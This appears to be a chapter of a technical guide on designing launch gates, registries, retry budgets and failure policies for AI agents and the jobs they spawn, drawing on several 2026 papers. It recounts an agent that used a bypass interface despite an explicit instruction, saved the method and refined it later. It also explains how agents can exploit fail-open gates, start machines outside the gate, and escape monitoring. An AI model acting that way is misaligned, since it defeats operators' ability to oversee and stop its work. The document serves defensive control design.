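Suppose the repairs work and the platform settles at 2 overrides a month. Some months will have none and others 4 or 5, so the team needs to know how large a number should worry it. If overrides happen independently at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each monthly count. For an average of 2, the chance of 8 or more is

1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + … + 2⁷/7!) ≈ 0.0011

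or about once in 900 months. A team that sees 8 can be fairly sure that something has changed.

However, waiting for a month to reach 8 is a poor way to notice smaller changes. The table compares alert levels. Its last column shows the average wait until a month reaches each level if the true average has doubled to 4 a month.

| Alert at | False alarm, on average | Time to notice a doubling, on average |
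|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | Every 7 months | 2 months |
| 5 or more | Every 19 months | 3 months |
| 6 or more | Every 5 years | 5 months |
| 7 or more | Every 18 years | 9 months |
| 8 or more | Every 76 years | 20 months |

A false alarm takes only an hour or two of reading, so 5 is a sensible threshold for a review. At 8, the team could require the owner of the normal path to explain the rise and propose a fix.

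Overrides are often not independent, because one incident can require several. The team should count all the overrides from an incident as one use, as with the six pods in the payments example. If the number of launches doubles, the expected number of overrides may double too, and the team should adjust the alert level.

The baseline should otherwise stay fixed until somebody decides to change it. Suppose a platform starts with 2 overrides a month, the number grows by 10% each month, and the team compares each month with the average of the previous three. After a year, the count is about 6.3 and the moving baseline is 5.2, so the increase looks like ordinary variation even though the count has more than tripled since the start.

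## Applying the rules to AI agents and the workloads they launch

So far the launcher has mostly been a person or a simple program. An AI agent retries faster, and one approved launch can lead to many more. If the gate rejects its request, an agent may also look for other ways to finish its task, including ones nobody anticipated.

### How agents respond to a refusal

A job that retries every 15 minutes takes ten and a half days to reach a 63% chance of getting past a fail-open gate, but an agent that retries every second takes 17 minutes.

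In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested how refusals affect an agent that handles simulated airline bookings. Before the agent changed a booking, four gates checked the change against the airline's rules. With the small model GPT-4o mini, the gates rejected 132 calls, spread over 83 of 250 trials. Each time, the agent received a reason and could try something else. Overall success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 750 trials found almost the same gain. On the 26 tasks where a gate rejected at least one call, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, but the agent still failed in about two-thirds of trials.

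*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) recounts an incident in which, according to the developers, an agent found an interface that bypassed the rules of its task environment and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. The agent then saved the method, and the system refined it in later sessions. One incident doesn't show how common this is, but it is enough reason to keep an agent's retries under someone else's control.

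The program that launches jobs for the agent can provide this control by setting a retry budget. In Zabolotnii's design, each action has a limited number of retries, and switching to another component also uses one. When none are left, the system can only ask a person, wait or stop. With a budget of five attempts, a job with no registry entry has about a 0.5% chance of encountering a random gate failure.

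The launcher also has to recognise a reworded request. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate that converts each action to a standard form, so two descriptions of the same action get the same identifier. In a test on a single machine, Fatmi, who works for the gate's developer, sent it a million duplicate requests from 64 parallel workers, and it never carried out the action twice. Standard forms can remove differences in field order or naming, but an agent that splits one job into two makes requests that really are different. The launcher should therefore also limit how many refusals an agent can receive in total.

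When the gate is down, telling the agent to wait is better than refusing its request, since refusing encourages it to try again. Faramesh can defer an action until somebody approves it. In one test, 500 requests waited for the same approval, and 95% of them received the result within 8.4 milliseconds of its arrival. A launcher could hold a request in the same way and check it again when the gate recovers.

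The wording of a refusal also affects what an agent does next. "This job has no registry entry, so ask its owner to register it" gives the agent something useful to do, but a detailed list of failed checks may help it find a request that passes. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), which describes a gate for robots controlled by language models, notes that reason codes may leak information to an attacker. The launcher can give the agent one permitted next step and log the details for the owner.

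### Why a gate on the agent does not cover what it starts

When an agent's pod passes the gate, the registry gains an entry for the agent. If the agent then starts a virtual machine, stopping the pod leaves the virtual machine running. The table lists the places to check.

| What the agent starts | Does a gate on pods check it? | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| A process in its own container | No | Stopping the agent's pod ends the process, so the agent's entry is enough |
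| Another pod | Yes | Require the pod to have its own entry, linked to the agent's |
| A schedule or template | Only the pods it creates later | Register the schedule itself, with an expiry date |
| A virtual machine or a job in another system | No | Let the agent request it only through a launcher that registers it |
| A task for another agent that is already running | No | Record the task under both agents, with a way to cancel it |

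The fourth row depends on credentials. An agent that holds a general password for a cloud account can start machines there without going through the launcher. Fatmi recommends issuing credentials only after the gate has approved an action and limiting them to that action. The system that carries out the action can also require proof of approval. In Fatmi's tests, that system rejected all 10,000 calls that went straight to a tool without such proof.

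A check before launch also can't detect what goes wrong later. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of controlling robot agents in 1,000 simulated trials. Methods that only checked actions beforehand detected none of the violations that arose during execution, because they were not designed to run then. Continuous monitoring detected 61.3%, which means that even it missed more than a third. An agent that starts something outside the gate's reach may therefore escape monitoring as well, so the launcher should be its only way to start lasting work.

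### Passing registration from parent to child

A job that an agent starts, called a child job, needs its own registry entry so that operators can stop it separately. It can inherit its owner and limits from its parent, so nobody has to fill in a form for each child. The procedure below combines ideas from the agent-gate papers with the registry described earlier, and nobody has published a trial of it.

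1. The agent asks the launcher for a child job. The launcher identifies the agent from its credential, because the agent could write any parent's identifier in the request.
2. The launcher reads the parent's entry. If the entry is missing, closed or expired, the launcher refuses.
3. The registry takes one place from the family's allowance and writes the child's entry in a single transaction. This prevents two simultaneous requests from using the same place.
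4. The entry records the child's identifier, its parent, the first agent in the family, the owner and the way to stop the child. The child's permissions can't exceed the parent's, and its entry can't expire later.
5. When the pod is about to start, the gate checks the child's entry and confirms that the family is still open.

If the launch fails, the launcher closes the child's entry and returns its place to the allowance.

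AuthGuard-R uses a similar limit on authority. An authorised person signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, places and objects, and sets an expiry time. The language model can propose any plan, but it can't add to the permissions the person signed. The mission also names one robot, so a second robot can't use it. For the same reason, a child job should have its own credential instead of a copy of its parent's. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a short-lived identity for each running agent and a separate short-lived permission for each class of action.

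An agent and all its descendants have to share one allowance for starting jobs. If each agent may instead start ten others, one agent can have 10 children, 100 grandchildren and 1,000 great-grandchildren, or 1,110 descendants, without any of them breaking the rule. A shared allowance of 20 limits the total to 21 jobs, including the first agent, whichever agents start them.

If every registry entry records the first agent in its chain of launches, an operator can find the whole family of agents and jobs with one search. Before stopping anything, the operator should close the family in the registry so that the gate refuses new members. Otherwise the family can grow while the operator works through the list. For example, an agent that starts a job every ten seconds adds 12 jobs in two minutes. After closing the family, the operator stops schedules and parents before their children, as in reconciliation.

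When an agent finishes normally, the workloads it launched should end too by default, even if they are still doing useful work, because the program that was coordinating them has gone. If a workload needs to continue, the owner can register it as an independent job, and the registry can keep the link to its former parent so investigators can trace it.

Inheritance also helps find an agent that was admitted during an outage. If the agent isn't registered, the recovered gate refuses every child it tries to start, and the refusals point to the unregistered parent. This works only if exemptions and overrides don't pass to children. An exempt monitoring agent that starts a data-processing job should have to register that job like any other. An engineer's emergency credential should never be inside the pod it was used to start.

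If the registry is down, nobody can create entries for new children. The locally verified tokens described earlier can cover children the owner planned in advance, but a gate cut off from the registry can't check whether somebody has closed the family.

### Six answers to a gate that cannot decide

The 2026 designs disagree about what should happen to an agent's action when its gate fails.

Faramesh denies the action if the gate crashes or times out, and denies or defers it, depending on the configuration, if the network between the agent and the gate breaks. Fatmi justifies this on the grounds that agents issue refunds, deploy software and change access rights, and some of these actions can't be undone. In 200 tests that used timeouts and a kill switch, the gate denied or deferred every action. If the tests were independent, this result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up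 to about 1.5%. In normal operation, about 7 in 10,000 attempts counted as having run without valid approval. Fatmi attributes them to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced, but a reviewer should still ask why a gate meant to block every such attempt didn't score perfectly.

Zabolotnii also treats an unknown result as a refusal, and applies the same rule to human reviewers. If a required reviewer is unavailable or misses the deadline, the action waits or stops. The rule is meant for medical, legal and industrial decisions, where an overloaded reviewer doesn't justify proceeding. High scores elsewhere can't make up for a failed check. In 174 constructed cases from software development, a rule that added up risk scores using example weights and an example threshold allowed 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. After tuning in hindsight, the scoring rule matched the strict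 rule on every case.

Both rules did badly on a further 124 cases, which another company's language model had written without seeing the checks. The strict rule allowed 35 of 79 planted faults (44%) because it had no checks for them. Failing closed helps only when a check exists but returns no result. A gate that checks an agent's registry entry, but not whether the agent can start virtual machines, will approve the agent even when all its checks are working.

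Sharma's EHV is the strictest of the designs. Each machine must regularly prove to an outside authority that it is running the expected enforcement software and rules. The proof lasts 60 seconds in the healthcare example. If the machine can't renew it, EHV blocks every action until the connection returns, so that no agent keeps acting under outdated rules. Sharma admits that an attacker who keeps the network divided could halt every agent in the affected area, and recommends extra routes to the authority, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

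The disruption this rule causes depends on what it halts. A registration gate that fails closed for 43 minutes delays 600 launches on the example platform. If the platform applied EHV's rule to every action, and its jobs lasted six hours, about 5,000 running jobs would also stop acting for at least 42 of those minutes. That may be right for an agent that prescribes drugs, but it is excessive for a registered agent that is sorting documents. Even EHV allows some delay between changing a rule and enforcing it. Sharma calculates that at 500,000 actions an hour, up to 8,194 could run under an old rule before the next renewal.

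The evidence for EHV comes from a model checker, a program that explores every state of a simplified design. The checker found no forbidden action in 324 distinct states, but the model contained only one agent. Sharma has planned tests on real hardware, including one with a broken network.

AuthGuard-R also rejects actions when its checks or registry fail, but a robot that can't do anything may be dangerous. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore suggest a separate, narrow policy that approves a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a safe position and asking for help. In 240 attack trials of the ordinary rules, two language models proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and the gate rejected all of them. The trials did not test the emergency policy.

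A mistake in the same experiments shows why emergency actions need precise conditions. An early policy was supposed to let a robot return to base only when its battery was low, but it left out the battery condition, so the gate accepted an unwarranted return. On the example platform, an agent could have standing permission to save its work, stop itself and its descendants, and ask its owner for help, none of which starts a workload. The permission to stop others must cover only the agent's descendants, or a malfunctioning agent could shut down somebody else's jobs.

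*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes that an action's risk should determine whether the gate fails open or closed. Irreversible operations, privileged tools and actions with a large physical effect fail closed, and each blocked action gets a priority review. Lower-risk actions may fail open, but the system must log them and pass them on for later review. If failures continue, the whole system moves to a restricted mode so that a slow or broken gate doesn't cause further failures. The paper reports no results for this rule, as neither of its two main demonstrations tests a timeout.

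It is the most practical of the six for a platform with varied work, provided that the agent can't choose its own risk level. AuthGuard-R applies the same principle to approvals by having trusted code, not the language model's description, determine how risky an action is. The log must also be stored separately from the gate so that it survives the outage.

Reddy and colleagues' airline gates, by contrast, fail open. If a gate's own code raises an exception, the system records the error and lets the call through, so that a bug in a gate doesn't block legitimate work. In their tests, only 5% of the rejections by one of the four gates were correct, but failing open doesn't prevent such false blocks, because that gate was working and applying a poor rule. The reported gains in task success came from the gates' rejections and don't show whether failing open helped.

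Failing open is easier to defend when the system behind the gate makes the same check. Reddy and colleagues' gates added little in a retail test, where the shop's own tools already rejected forbidden changes. On the example platform, the CEL rule does part of this second check.

| Design | When the gate gives no decision | What the tests covered | Specified without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faramesh (Fatmi) | Deny or defer | Timeouts and a kill switch, on one machine | A broken network between agent and gate |
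| Runtime Assurance Contracts (Zabolotnii) | Retry within a budget, ask a person, wait or stop | Constructed cases, including unseen ones | Use in hospitals, courts and factories |
| EHV (Sharma) | Halt all actions once the proof expires | A simplified model with one agent | Real hardware and network failures |
| AuthGuard-R (Chepuri and Srivastava) | Reject, except for a few emergency actions | Attacks on the ordinary rules | The emergency actions |
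| Alignment Flywheel (Malomgré and Simoens) | Depends on the risk | Blocking, review and rule updates | Timeouts and the restricted mode |
| Airline gates (Reddy and colleagues) | Allow and record the error | Task success and the accuracy of each gate | The benefit of allowing calls after an error |

These tests are evidence that the gates can block what they recognise, but none compares failing open with failing closed on the same workload. The choice between the two still depends mainly on how much harm a missed check or a refused launch would do.

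### Finding out what an agent product does

Many organisations will use the checks built into a commercial agent product. Microsoft Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, can use an outside threat detector. The coding agent Claude Code supports hooks (programs that run at set points, such as just before an action) and managed settings, which an administrator controls centrally. A model gateway, a server that passes requests between agents and language models, can apply rules to those requests.

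For each check, an administrator needs to know the timeout, what happens when it runs out, and who can change that outcome. An update can change these defaults, so the administrator should measure them in the installed version by causing each fault with a harmless test action.

| Check | Faults to cause | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Outside threat detector | Stop it, delay its answer, and make it return an error | How long the agent waits, whether it then acts, and whether an administrator can choose to block |
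| Hook | Make it crash, hang, and return an unreadable answer | Which of these block the action, the time limit, and whether a user can remove the hook |
| Managed settings | Disconnect the settings server, then start the tool on a new machine and on one that has run before | Whether the tool starts, and whether it uses old settings or none |
| Model gateway | Stop a rule's outside service while the gateway keeps running | Whether requests still reach the model, and whether agents can reach it by another route |

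The faults need separate tests because a product may treat them differently. For example, it may block an action when a hook returns a refusal but allow the action when the hook crashes. The administrator should repeat the tests after every update and record the results with the version number.

These checks also cover different things from a registration gate. A model gateway checks what an agent sends to its model. If the gateway blocks everything, the agent can't choose new actions, but jobs it started earlier keep running. A hook may receive the command that starts a job but have no information from the registry. The administrator can connect a hook to the launcher to warn the agent early when a job has no registry entry, but the gate on the job itself should make the final decision.

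### A policy for three classes of agent job

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had launched workloads without required monitoring and that smaller models had been exempt. It said it planned to require a safety case (a reasoned argument that the risks are acceptable) for each category of workload and to terminate workloads without one. Writing rules for each category also makes sense for the example platform. Its categories should depend on what a job can do, because even an agent running on a small model can start a large job.

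Suppose the platform's 20,000 daily jobs fall into three classes. Quick readers use existing documents to answer a waiting user. They can't change anything or start other work, and the platform ends them after ten minutes. Writers can change records, send messages or deploy software, but can't start other workloads. Coordinators can start jobs of any class. Each job they start is classed by what that job itself can do.

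| | Quick readers | Writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches a day | 14,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Gate gives no answer | Fail open, up to 50 launches an hour | Fail closed, and the launcher retries | Fail closed, and the launcher holds the request |
| Exemptions | None | One named program at a time, registered by hand, for 30 days | None |
| Override | None | One engineer, with confirmation from a second person within an hour | Two people, before the launch |
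| Children | None | None | At most 20 in the whole family |

When the gate fails at random on 0.1% of launches, 14 quick readers a day start unchecked. Launchers register jobs before starting them, but 2% of jobs lack an entry, so about two unregistered readers start each week, and each ends within ten minutes. The failures also delay five writers and one coordinator a day.

The limit of 50 matters in a long outage. During 43 minutes without an answer, the platform would normally start 420 quick readers, 150 writers and 30 coordinators. The readers use up their 50 unchecked launches in about five minutes, and the platform then switches their gate to fail closed. On average, one of those 50 readers is unregistered, compared with about eight if there were no limit. The remaining 370 users get an error message, so a platform whose readers handle urgent questions might choose a higher limit.

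Kubernetes doesn't change the failure policy from Ignore to Fail by itself, so a small program outside the gate has to watch the count of fail-open calls and make the change. The program's account should be able to edit only that webhook's configuration. If the program stops working, the readers' gate stays open, so the team should include the program in the outage tests.

The readers need their own namespaces so that their gate can have a separate failure policy. However, a coordinator could then start a powerful child in a readers' namespace during an outage. To prevent this, a CEL rule should accept pods there only if they come from the readers' launcher and have no credentials for changing data or starting work. No agent should be able to change the namespace labels or use an override, even if its owner is allowed to.

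Writers' exemptions follow the procedure for the supplier's monitoring program, and their overrides follow the payments example. Coordinators need two approvers because one launch can lead to 21 running jobs. A coordinator started by override gets no allowance for child jobs until the gate is working again, so the override can't lead to jobs that nobody has approved.

Suppose a coordinator registers at 10:00 with an allowance of 20 and an expiry time of 14:00. By 10:20 it has started eight writers. The gate then fails, and the coordinator requests a ninth. The launcher holds the request and tells the coordinator to wait. At 10:35 the launcher alerts the owner, who checks the first results and finds that the writers are changing the wrong customer records.

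At 10:40 the owner orders a stop. The registry still works, so an operator closes the family, stops the coordinator and then stops all eight writers, using the instructions in their entries. The gate recovers at 11:03. Before starting the ninth writer, the launcher checks the family's entry again, finds it closed and cancels the request.
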